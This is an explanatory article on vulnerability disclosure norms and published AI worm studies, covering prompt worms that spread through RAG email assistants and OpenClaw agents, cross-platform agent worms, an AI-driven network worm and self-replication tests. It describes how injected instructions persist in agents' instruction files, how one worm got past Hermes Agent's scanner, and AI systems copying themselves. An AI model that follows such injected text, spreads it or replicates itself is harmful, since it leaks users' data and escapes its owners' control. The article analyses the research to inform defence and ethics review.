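# Publishing research on attacks against AI systems: disclosure norms and the AI worm demonstrations

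## Disclosure norms inherited from computer security

Attack research builds or tests ways to make a system fail or do harm, usually to help defend it. For example, a team might try to make a company's email assistant leak private messages, then tell the company how it succeeded. What the team learns could help an attacker as much as a defender. Disclosure norms are the customs about whom to tell first, how long to wait before publishing, and how much to publish. Computer security researchers developed these norms between the late 1980s and about 2010 for flaws in ordinary software, and researchers who attack artificial intelligence (AI) systems have largely adopted them. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups had to apply them to an awkward case, working worms that spread through AI systems.

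### Basic terms

A proof of concept is a working demonstration that an attack is possible, built as evidence, not for use. A typical one exploits a flaw in a web browser just to open the computer's calculator, which is harmless but proves that an attacker could have run something worse. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as reading a user's inbox and sending replies.

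Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads that the system follows as an instruction. For example, a stranger's email might contain a line asking for the user's contact list, and the user's AI assistant might read the email and send the list.

Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, defined a computer worm in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) as a program that can run by itself and can spread a fully working version of itself to other machines. He distinguished worms from viruses, which attach themselves to other programs and run only when those programs do. He needed the distinction because he was writing about the best-known worm, which had overrun part of the internet four weeks earlier.

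### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the Second Circuit in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how inadequate network security was by exploiting defects he had discovered. He designed the worm to use little computing time and to avoid machines that already held a copy. But he worried that administrators would block it by making clean machines report that they were infected, so he had it copy itself one time in seven even when a machine reported an infection. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach machines that already held a copy, and duplicates accumulated until machines slowed or crashed.

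When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and the two sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Cleaning up cost each affected installation between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

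Nobody established exactly how many machines the worm reached. Press reports put the number as high as 6,000, about one in ten on the network, while some researchers told the Los Angeles Times that it could be under 1,000 (*Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case*). Morris's intent was also less clear before the court ruled on it. Spafford (1991), writing before the trial in *The Internet Worm Incident*, considered the motive a mystery and was puzzled that people defended Morris by saying he had wanted to prove a point about security. Spafford observed that the code contained nothing that would deliberately damage a system, but also no mechanism for halting the spread.

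The argument about publication started within days. The worm had travelled mostly in compiled form, which people cannot easily read, but by the morning of 4 November groups at MIT and Berkeley had each reconstructed readable source code. On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, a division of the US National Security Agency, convened a meeting of researchers and officials. Spafford, who was invited but could not attend, reported that those present decided not to release their reconstructed code to the public because they felt that the worm used too many little-known techniques and that the code would give other attackers a framework. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) list eleven recommendations, beginning with a central coordination centre, but none deals with withholding the code, so the record of that decision comes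 mostly from Spafford.

The Los Angeles Times separately reported, in *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of ‘Virus’ Program*, that officials from the Center asked Purdue to remove its files on the worm from a place where outsiders could reach them. Purdue agreed, although it did not think the files were dangerous. Spafford told the reporter that someone with a significant part of the source code might build something worse, but that the people running the affected computers had a valid wish to see the code to be sure they had closed every hole. He also thought that controlling the information was "a losing battle", since hundreds of copies of the worm were already circulating.

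By 8 December he knew of at least eleven reconstructed versions and guessed that ten times as many were finished or under way. He thought withholding the code could only delay others from getting it, because too many people had the skill to reproduce it. His report was a kind of compromise that researchers still use. It explained in detail how the worm worked and how to fix the flaws, but left out almost all of the source code.

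### Secrecy and the full-disclosure movement

After an intruder broke into a military network at the end of November 1988, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, quickly set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. It later became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).

CERT also became a clearing house for newly found flaws. According to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001), writing in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, people sent their findings to CERT, whose staff verified them, alerted the vendors (the companies that make the software) and published the details once a fix was available. Because CERT would not publish without a fix, a vendor could ignore a report without CERT making the flaw public. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws stayed open for years. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security engineer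 Adam Shostack recalled an acquaintance whose report sat with CERT and the computer maker Sun for two years in the early 1990s. This is one second-hand case, but it fits Schneier's account.

Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw immediately, without waiting for a fix. It grew out of frustration with this arrangement. In the 1990s researchers began posting their findings to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where customers, journalists and attackers could all read them. They expected embarrassment to make vendors fix flaws where private letters had failed. Schneier thought the tactic had worked, and that the industry, which used to belittle flaws, now hurried to fix them.

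Supporters also denied that keeping a flaw secret protected anyone before it was patched. The honest person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, according to an article published by USENIX (1999), an association of systems programmers and administrators. Attackers may already have had a working exploit for months or years. In a number of cases, an exploit surfaced between the private report and the patch, either because word leaked or because someone else found the same flaw.

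Schneier argued for publishing code as well as descriptions of flaws. A vendor can deny that a vaguely described flaw is real, and can call a precisely described one theoretical if no code is published. Working code removes both excuses and lets outsiders check that a patch closes the hole.

The best-known reply came from Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) argued that the security community had supplied the blueprints for five worms that had struck in the past year, including Code Red and Nimda. All five exploited flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code and its file names. Culp argued that the instructions did not help administrators, who can install a patch without knowing how the attack works. Publication had not frightened users into action either.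 Vendors had released the relevant patches as much as a year before some of the attacks, but few people had installed them.

The copied file names are good evidence that worm writers worked from published material. But they don't show whether the same people would have failed without it, or whether vendors would have written the patches without public pressure. Full-disclosure supporters cared about the second question. In practice, Schneier and Culp disagreed less than their language suggests. Schneier agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible, and he wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice. Culp wanted people to keep discussing flaws, but only after a patch was out and without instructions for exploiting them.

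### A fixed waiting period

CERT/CC had already adopted a compromise. On 3 October 2000, it announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October it would publish every flaw 45 days after it was first reported, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Such a policy sets a disclosure deadline, a date on which the finder or coordinator will publish even if the flaw has not been fixed. Vendors still received a private warning, as under the old system, but they could no longer delay publication indefinitely.

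The current text of CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline. The staff consider it already tough for a large organisation to meet and think a shorter one would not help. They also reject waiting indefinitely for a fix, because researchers who see no prospect of orderly publication often feel they have no choice but to go public themselves. Active attacks are likely to shorten the period, while a flaw that requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system will lengthen it. CERT/CC may decline to publish some reports.

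Critics attacked CERT's 45-day wait from the start. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that it helped "the bad guys", who did not need that long, though he conceded that CERT could hardly satisfy both camps. In the same year, a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy proposed a much shorter deadline. The second version of his RFPolicy gave a vendor five working days to respond to the person who had reported a bug, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*. The vendor only had to reply in that time, which is easier than finishing a repair.

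### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

During the 2000s, vendors and many researchers used the term "responsible disclosure" for reporting a flaw privately and publishing it later. Most vendors interpreted the term strictly, to mean that the finder tells only the vendor until the vendor issues a patch. The name was a problem because it made anyone who published earlier, for whatever reason, irresponsible by definition.

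The dispute over disclosure intensified in June 2010, when Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, published attack code for a serious flaw in Windows XP five days after reporting it to Microsoft. He said the company would not commit to a patch date. Microsoft replied that it had only asked for the rest of the week to decide on one. Some researchers condemned Ormandy and others defended him.

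In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), members of Google's security team objected to the term "responsible disclosure". They had seen more and more vendors invoke it to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws. They argued that leaving a flaw unfixed for that long could itself be irresponsible, and that vendors had a responsibility as well as researchers. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. Google lengthened this to 90 days in 2015, the same deadline that its bug-hunting team, Google Project Zero (2019), sets for vendors.

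Microsoft responded two days later by replacing the term "responsible disclosure". Katie Moussouris introduced the new term in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), writing that "responsible" was too subjective and that a name describing the process would be better. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing after a fix or an agreed date. Microsoft allowed details to come out before a patch only if attackers were already using the flaw. It chose this condition because many independent observers can see whether attacks are happening.

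Microsoft's change from "responsible" to "coordinated" disclosure was mostly a renaming. In Computerworld's *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*, Mike Reavey of Microsoft said the two terms meant the same thing. He rejected any single timeline, arguing that a faulty update protects no one. The researcher Dino Dai Zovi was glad to see the "loaded" word go but wanted Microsoft to accept the 60-day limit too. Dan Kaminsky, who had organised a large multi-vendor repair of the internet's naming system two years earlier, thought the fundamental question was still how long to wait before disclosing a flaw.

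A little earlier, in April 2010, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had dropped the first word from the title of its draft standard, "Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure", as Moussouris noted in Microsoft's *Listening on All Ports*. ISO published the finished standard in 2014 as ISO/IEC 29147, which covers how vendors receive reports and issue advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they investigate and repair the flaws. Together, the two standards gave vendors written procedures for much of what had been custom.

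### GPT-2 and the move to AI

The older name, "responsible disclosure", was still in use in 2019, when the AI company OpenAI applied it to a language model. That February, the company announced GPT-2, which could write plausible passages of prose, but did not immediately release the trained weights of its larger versions. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who has them can run the model.) OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. It released smaller versions first and larger ones later, and called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

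In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) traced how the debate that followed drew on ideas from computer security. OpenAI had taken its case for waiting from that field, and its critics responded with the case for openness, which had often been made there.

A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, so that researchers could study the threat and develop ways of detecting it. The team published the code for building it but at first gave the weights for the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email. It released them to everyone some months later. Rowan Zellers, one of Grover's builders, defended publication by arguing that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders needed to know the attack, and that secrecy was poor protection. These arguments would have been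 familiar to Spafford's readers.

Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay because he did not think such models were dangerous. When he later released his own team's model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they were a reason for openness, citing information security research as the precedent. Two master's students at Brown University published their own replication of GPT-2 to prove that partial release was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also objected to the length of OpenAI's delay, since software flaws often stay private for only about a month.

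The replication is the most substantial of these arguments because it tested a claim about attackers in practice. It showed that two capable students could rebuild the model. It did not show how many people with bad intentions had similar skill and computing power, and the comparison with software bugs could not show that either. Shevlane and Dafoe, who had their own theory of when publication helps defenders, warned AI researchers against adopting computer security's conclusions along with its vocabulary.

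### Three assumptions under the norm

Full disclosure and coordinated disclosure are both ways of getting a flaw repaired, though they are usually presented as opposites. Full disclosure shames the vendor and coordinated disclosure gives it time, but both rely on the same assumptions about the repair.

One assumption behind these norms is that an identifiable person or organisation can fix the flawed system. CERT/CC has to know which vendor to forward a report to, and the public has to know whom to pressure.

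The norm also assumes that a fix exists, or that engineers can make one in a reasonable time. Waiting periods of 45, 60 or 90 days are estimates of how long making the fix should take. These estimates are usually sound for software. Shevlane and Dafoe note that engineers can often write a patch within weeks, and that the patch removes the flaw completely.

Finally, the norm assumes that whoever writes the fix can distribute it to the people who need it. This was the hard part in 1988, because patches for the Morris worm travelled over the same network that the worm was overloading, several versions circulated at once, and administrators could not tell which to trust. Much software now updates itself over the internet, and a website's owner can repair it for every visitor at once.

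The people who shaped the norm knew it had limits. CERT/CC allows extra time when a fix requires changing a standard. Schneier supported full disclosure but thought it wrong to publish a flaw in a critical system, such as air traffic control, if the flaw was hard to fix and an attack would do serious harm.

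## What the AI worm demonstrations did and found

Journalists use the term "AI worm" for two things. A prompt worm is an injected instruction that makes an AI system copy it into output that other AI systems will read. For example, an email assistant might read a message containing the instruction and copy the instruction into a reply, which the recipient's assistant then reads. An AI-driven worm is malware that breaks into computers and copies itself, using a language model to choose the attack on each machine. It might try a stolen password on one office computer and an old software flaw on the next.

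The two kinds of worm threaten different people. A prompt worm can spread only among AI systems that read one another's output, while an AI-driven worm can infect a computer even if its owner has never used AI. By Spafford's definitions, a prompt worm is arguably closer to a virus than to a worm, because its text does nothing until an AI system reads it.

### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) presented the earliest of the prompt worms, which they named Morris II after the 1988 worm. They studied email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before writing, such an assistant searches the user's stored mail for related messages and gives them to the language model as background.

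In the scenario, the attacker only has to send the victim an email, which the victim's assistant stores with the rest of the mail. Later, when the victim asks for help with a different email, the assistant may retrieve the attacker's message as background, and the language model may follow the instruction in it. If it does, the draft will contain private details from the victim's other mail, along with a copy of the instruction. Once the victim sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores the instruction too. The private details go to the victim's correspondents, not the attacker, so the worm could embarrass people but would be a poor tool for spying.

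The team tested the worm on an assistant it had built itself, which ran mainly on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and did not try it on any commercial product. The mail came from a public collection of real messages from the energy company Enron. The researchers picked 20 employees at random, gave each a mailbox of 100 messages, and added the worm's email to each mailbox. The assistant then wrote 3,000 drafts. A third were new emails written from a subject line, a third expanded on text the employee had written, and a third were replies to incoming mail.

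An attack counted as a full success if the assistant retrieved the worm's email, leaked at least one private detail and copied the instruction word for word. When the assistant used 20 messages as background, the success rate was about 20% for replies and expanded drafts, or roughly one new infection for every five emails. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the subject lines had less in common with the worm's text, so the assistant retrieved it less often.

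Retrieval was the main obstacle in other tests too. In one test, the researchers let the assistant retrieve 70% of the mailbox and changed only the harmless opening of the worm's email, and the worm's retrieval rate ranged from 19.5% to 77.1%. The rate also depended on the software that measures how similar two messages are. With 60% of the mailbox retrieved, the assistant retrieved the worm 57.1% of the time using Google's software and 19.9% using the smallest alternative.

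The small mailboxes probably made the worm look more infectious than it would be in an office. Twenty messages made up about a fifth of each test mailbox, but many real mailboxes hold thousands, so the worm's email would compete with far more emails for the same 20 places.

The researchers separately measured how well the instruction survived repeated copying. They passed it along chains of 20 employees, in 50 random orders, and assumed that each assistant had retrieved it. The success rate stayed above 90% until the 11th step, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th, depending on how much other mail the assistant was reading. The rate also varied by model, staying near 100% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but dropping to 64% by the 20th step with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures leave out retrieval, where the worm failed most often, so they do not give the chance of an outbreak reaching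 11 people in a row.

Nobody sent these emails. The researchers treated each draft as if the user had sent it unchanged, so the tests did not measure how many users would notice the extra text and delete it.

Cohen and colleagues also built a defence called Virtual Donkey, which compares a model's input with its output to find signs of copying. It detected every worm in the tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. It remained effective when the researchers changed the worm's wording, its purpose and the collection of emails.

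*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, renamed the worm RAGworm and reported that each infected assistant infected 20 others within one to three days. If the earlier rate of one infection per five emails still applied, each assistant would have to send 100 emails in that time, or 33 to 100 a day, to at least 20 people whose assistants were not yet infected. The speed of the spread therefore depends on how many emails people send and how many different people they email, as well as on the worm.

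### AgentWorm

The assistant in Morris II could do little except write drafts. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers to run a more capable personal AI agent. The agent can run commands, edit files and exchange messages on more than 50 messaging platforms. The OpenClaw project counted over 40,000 active copies in April 2026. The researchers ran the unmodified program in an isolated private network.

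A prompt worm can last much longer in an agent that can edit files. An OpenClaw agent loads its standing instructions from files each time it starts, and it can edit those files. If it adds the worm to them, it will treat the worm as part of its owner's instructions from then on.

The researchers tried three delivery routes: a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a direct message in a shared chat. They combined each route with three kinds of harmful action and five language models, and ran every combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials in all. A trial succeeded only if the worm got into the agent's files, carried out its action after a restart, and passed itself on when the agent received a routine message. The infected agent could approach its target up to three times, for up to eight conversational turns each time.

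Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, with large differences between models and routes.

| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

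Add-ons were the most reliable way to attack four of the five models. GLM-5, for example, resisted most web pages and direct messages but accepted nine in ten malicious add-ons. Repeated attempts also raised the worm's success rate. It succeeded against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, on the first attempt in 22% of trials and within three attempts in 40%.

When Zhang and colleagues sent direct messages to agents running GLM-5, the success rate ranged from 16% to 62% depending on which harmful action the worm carried. These figures do not support their conclusion that success was independent of the action.

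The researchers restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the worm was still in the agents' files every time. In another 90 trials, they let the worm spread from agent to agent for up to five steps. It averaged 4.8 steps through add-ons and 4.1 through web pages, but only 3.0 through direct messages, because each agent reworded the message slightly and made it less persuasive. The add-on chains could probably have gone further without the five-step cap.

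The researchers then estimated what would happen if the worm got loose among 40,000 agents. They used a standard epidemic model in which infected agents pass on the worm and their owners occasionally clean them. If each agent contacts *k* others per cycle, a fraction *s* of contacts cause an infection, and owners clean a fraction *γ* of infected agents per cycle, then the outbreak settles at an infected share of:

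1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + k × s)

The numerator depends on how fast owners clean infected agents, and the denominator on how fast the worm spreads. The team assumed five contacts per cycle. With Kimi-K2.5's success rate of 40%, *k* × *s* is 2, so the denominator is ln 3, or about 1.10. If owners clean half of all infected agents each cycle, the numerator is about 0.69 and the infected share settles at 37%. If they clean only 5%, it settles at about 95%.

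The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions. The researchers chose the figure of five contacts per cycle, and in the model all agents are equally connected and equally vulnerable. If the model instead uses one contact per cycle, along with the average success rate and the faster cleaning, the outbreak dies out.

#### Defences against AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues also tested several defences, using four of the five models. They first added warnings taken from setups that OpenClaw users had shared to the agent's instructions. General advice to be careful cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside text as data brought it to 53%. An explicit rule against changing its own files on a stranger's instructions brought it to 37%.

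Restricting which commands the agent could run stopped every harmful action, so the overall success rate fell to zero. That figure was misleading, because the worm still got into the agent's files in 75% of trials and passed itself on in 70%. The researchers compared these agents to people who carry a disease without symptoms.

Sandboxing stopped the worm completely. OpenClaw has an optional setting that runs the agent's tools inside a disposable container, a sealed-off part of the computer. Any changes the tools make disappear when the session ends, so the worm never reaches the agent's permanent files. This protection works even if the model notices nothing suspicious, which makes the result more convincing than a low success rate over a few trials would be. The researchers did not test attacks that escape the container, which would bypass the protection.

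Few people seem to use the setting. The team found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none had the setting turned on. But people who publish their configurations may not be typical, and only 14 of the files the team collected came from active deployments.

The researchers also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program with a similar design. Hermes's built-in scanner blocked the original add-ons every time, but the adapted ones got past it and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. The same route had worked 91% of the time on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes's extra checks helped, but the worm did not depend on a flaw found only in OpenClaw.

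The test conditions favoured the worm. The chat channels were quiet, while real ones carry other messages that might distract an agent from the worm's. The agents ran with default settings, and no human was watching who might have noticed an odd request. Zhang and colleagues accept that a real outbreak would move more slowly and fail more often at each step.

### Worms that cross between platforms

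AgentWorm needed adapting before it worked on a second program. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) built a worm that could move between different agent programs without being adapted. They tested three open-source programs, whose names they withheld while disclosure was under way.

The researchers first wrote a tool that analyzes a program's source code to find files where a worm could persist, meaning files that an agent can write to and that the program later feeds back to the language model. It found 31 such files across the three programs. The agents were more likely to follow text presented to the model as a user's message than text in its background instructions, and the programs presented 26 of the 31 files as user messages.

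The worm infected a chain of three agents on each program, and another chain that crossed between programs. A single message started each chain, and no human did anything after that. The agents check for tasks on a schedule, and the worm spread during these checks. Zha and Wang expect that it could reach every connected agent within minutes if the checks were frequent. The worm also passed from an agent with few permissions to one with more, and sent out private files from an agent's workspace.

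These results show that the worm can spread across programs but give little indication of how often it would. Zha and Wang recorded the outcome for each program as a yes or no and left detailed measurements for a later version. They report 100% compliance with both models they compared, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are small, older models, so the results may not apply to the best current ones.

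Removing one of an agent's permissions gave only partial protection. An infected agent that could not send messages did not spread the worm but stayed infected. If it could send messages but not write files, it kept no copy of the worm but could still pass it on. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

Zha and Wang's own defence targets a sequence of three events. An agent writes text from an untrusted source into a file, the program later loads that file into the model's context, and the agent then does something risky, such as messaging another agent. The defence tracks which files contain untrusted text and blocks them from loading while the agent can take risky actions. If the agent has to read something new from outside, such as an incoming message, the defence removes its ability to take those actions afterwards.

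They prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules, provided the system checks every relevant file access and correctly labels everything derived from untrusted text. In tests on one of the three programs, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and they report that ordinary work continued. But read strictly, the rules would stop an assistant from answering a stranger's email until something outside the model cleared it to reply. How much useful work the assistant can still do will depend on how often it needs that clearance and who gives it.

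These studies used either a purpose-built assistant or open-source programs. Håkon Måløy's July 2026 demonstration involved a major commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word.

### The Toronto worm

On 2 June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto published a paper on an AI-driven worm. Ordinary worms usually rely on one flaw or a fixed set of them. In 2017, for example, WannaCry exploited a single Windows flaw, which organisations could fix by installing a patch. The Toronto worm looks for different flaws on each machine, so no single patch would stop it (Fortune, *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, 2026).

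The worm uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The team chose a model published in 2025 and did not retrain it. The model fits on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models. The worm is designed to run the model on infected computers with suitable GPUs, and copies on other computers send their questions to those machines. The attacker would pay nothing for computing power after the launch, and no AI company could cut off the worm's access to the model.

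The researchers built a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers, and sealed it off from the internet. The machines ran various versions of Linux and Windows and stood in for servers, workstations and smart devices. The researchers planted at least one flaw in each machine, either a well-known software flaw or a common mistake such as a default password. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. Each run started from one infected machine, and the worm operated without human help.

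The worm could alter its own code, so the team did not trust the worm's logs. Separate programs checked each machine for evidence that the worm had taken control.

#### How much of the network it infected

On average, the worm found 31.3 flaws, took control of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. The paper summarised this as 73.8% of the network. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeated that figure, and Fortune rounded it to "nearly three-quarters".

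The published figure of 73.8% appears to be the share of discovered flaws that the worm exploited, because dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws found gives 73.8%, while dividing it by the 33 machines gives 70%. For a worm, the more natural measure is the share of machines that ended up running a copy, which is 20.4 out of 33, or 61.8%. That is 12 percentage points below the number in the press.

Results also varied between runs. The researchers illustrated the spread with a run they called representative, in which the worm compromised 27 machines, well above either average, over five generations of copies.

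#### How it succeeded despite frequent failures

Individual attacks were unreliable. The worm correctly identified the flaw in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%. In two-thirds of the failed exploits, it chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty code. It did better against Linux services than against websites or Windows.

The worm made up for failed attempts by retrying. When one copy failed to compromise a machine, another could try a different approach. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three attempts per machine would be enough to compromise 82% of the network. The worm compromised 70% in a week, which suggests that some machines were much harder for it to compromise than others.

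Early versions of the worm kept making mistakes when installing themselves on a new machine, so the researchers wrote special tools for this step. With those tools, the worm installed a working copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. The experiment therefore tested a language model together with a good deal of expert engineering, and did not show that someone could download the same model and simply ask it to build or become a worm.

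The team also set up three machines with flaws that had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), using public information it was given about the flaws rather than discovering them itself. For two of the flaws, a single document with published exploit instructions was enough. Culp complained in 2001 that worm writers were copying such instructions, and here a fairly small model could follow them without a human attacker's help.

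#### Technical limits

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network because it had to query the language model hundreds of times for each machine. A conventional worm repeats a prepared attack and can spread as fast as the network allows. Defenders would have more time to notice the Toronto worm, although faster chips and more efficient models would shorten that time.

The main experiments did not fully test whether the worm could run on stolen computing power. The team had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once, so a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for all of them. In a separate test, the worm installed both the model and a copy of itself on machines with GPUs in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Each part therefore worked, but the researchers did not run a full seven-day outbreak on captured GPUs, and they acknowledge that their spreading times may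 be optimistic as a result.

The network was also much easier to attack than a well-run company's. Every machine had a flaw to find, whereas a real worm would spend time on machines with no flaw it could use. The network was flat, so every machine could connect to every other. Many organisations divide their networks to prevent this. No antivirus software, active firewall or human defender tried to stop the worm. The researchers left out features that would have helped the worm hide. Outside security experts raised similar doubts about how realistic the test was.

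The results are good evidence that a language model small enough to run on one GPU can keep an attack going across varied machines for days without human direction. They are of little use for predicting how far the worm would spread in a particular company, because the team removed most of the obstacles that would determine this.

### Replication tests

Other researchers have studied the copying step separately, using replication tests to see whether an AI system can set up a working copy of itself. The system may not have to break into anything, so passing such a test does not make it a worm.

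In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate themselves. The researchers did not test whether the systems could spread through a varied network by attacking other computers.

Anthropic reported a more demanding test in October 2026. Only a very large model completed the full sequence, and it did so on deliberately exposed devices. The Toronto worm used a much smaller model but had tools built for copying itself. Model size therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a system can replicate unless one also knows what software surrounds the model and how well the targets are protected.

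### Comparison of the studies

| Study | What it established | What it did not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Morris II (Cohen and colleagues; Cohen) | An instruction in an email can make a test assistant leak private details and pass the instruction on, at a rate of about one infection per five emails | That it would spread through a commercial assistant, through large mailboxes, or past users who read their drafts |
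| AgentWorm (Zhang and colleagues) | A prompt worm can infect unmodified OpenClaw agents, survive restarts and spread for at least five steps; sandboxing stops it | How fast it would spread among real users, whose settings, contacts and attention vary |
| Cross-platform worm (Zha and Wang) | A prompt worm can pass between different agent programs without adaptation | How often it would succeed, or whether the proposed defence would suit everyday use |
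| Toronto worm | A small open-weight model with expert-built tools can spread through a vulnerable network for a week without human help, infecting 61.8% of machines on average | That it would get past active defenders, find rare flaws in a well-protected network, or sustain a full outbreak on captured GPUs |
| Fudan replication test | 11 of 32 AI systems could make working copies of themselves | That they could spread by breaking into other computers |
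| Anthropic replication test | A very large model could complete the full sequence on deliberately exposed devices | That it could do the same on devices with ordinary protection |

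## Ethics review and containment before the experiment

Disclosure norms apply once a researcher has found a flaw, but a researcher who plans to build a worm has to make decisions before the experiment, because the experiment itself could do damage. Morris released his worm onto the live internet, and it did its damage before his warning reached anyone. A team therefore has to decide whether an experiment is worth its risks and how to keep the attack inside the laboratory. Someone outside the team should check both decisions.

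### The Menlo Report

Security researchers usually start from the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapted the Belmont Report of 1979, which underlies US rules on research with human subjects. It kept Belmont's three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

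Respect for persons means getting informed consent from the people under study and considering others the research may affect. An attack experiment can involve such people even if it has no participants. The Morris II tests, for example, used emails from real Enron employees who never agreed to let an AI assistant search their messages. Those emails had been public for years, so the tests probably added little harm. A team that used a company's current mail would need a much better justification.

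Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible and weighing the remaining risks against the likely benefits. For an attack experiment, this includes asking whether a smaller experiment would provide the same evidence. For example, two computers are enough to test whether a language model can install a copy of itself on a second computer.

Justice concerns who bears the risks and who benefits. Worms do most damage to organisations that are slow to install patches, and these are often public services with old equipment. WannaCry, for example, disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Researchers who publish a worm gain a paper, while a hospital may bear much of the risk, so they should ask whether such a hospital could use the defences they plan to recommend.

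Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to check that their work is legal, to be open about their methods and to answer for the consequences. Morris's conviction shows that wanting to expose weak security is not a legal defence. The openness requirement can conflict with beneficence, since explaining how a worm works may help someone build another. The Menlo Report has no formula for resolving such conflicts.

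### Why university ethics boards rarely review malware

Most universities have an ethics board to protect human subjects, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. Under US federal rules, a study involves human subjects if researchers interact with living people or use identifiable private information about them. Studying how a worm spreads among virtual machines involves neither, so the board often has no authority over the work.

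In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers on AI systems that carry out cyberattacks and judged that ethics review did not apply to 44 of them. They note that experiments on isolated machines without human participants do not typically trigger a review.

Ethics review boards look for risks to people like the participants in a medical trial, whom the researchers can identify before it starts. An escaped worm puts anyone with a vulnerable computer at risk, and none of those people has consented.

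The USENIX Security conference's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) warns authors that ethics boards are not expected to understand computer security research well. A board that is good at judging consent forms may have no member who can judge whether a network is properly isolated.

Happe and Cito recommend consulting the ethics board whenever an attacking agent reaches its target over the public internet, even if the target is a test system, because an accident could affect third parties. This rule would extend review to some risky work that now goes unreviewed. But it would not cover experiments like the Toronto one, which ran on a sealed network. The safety of such experiments depends on how well the network is sealed, and the rule would not require anyone outside the team to check that.

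### The conferences' ethics rules

Conferences have partly filled this gap, since academic security researchers depend on them to publish their work. The most detailed rules for 2026 came from USENIX, which required an ethics appendix of up to one page in every submission. By default, the appendix had to contain a stakeholder analysis, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The authors identify everyone the research could affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself.
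2. They describe how the experiment could affect each group, and separately how publication could. They count violations of rights, such as privacy, as well as tangible harms such as financial loss.
3. They explain what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain.
4. They explain why they decided to do the research, and why they decided to publish it.

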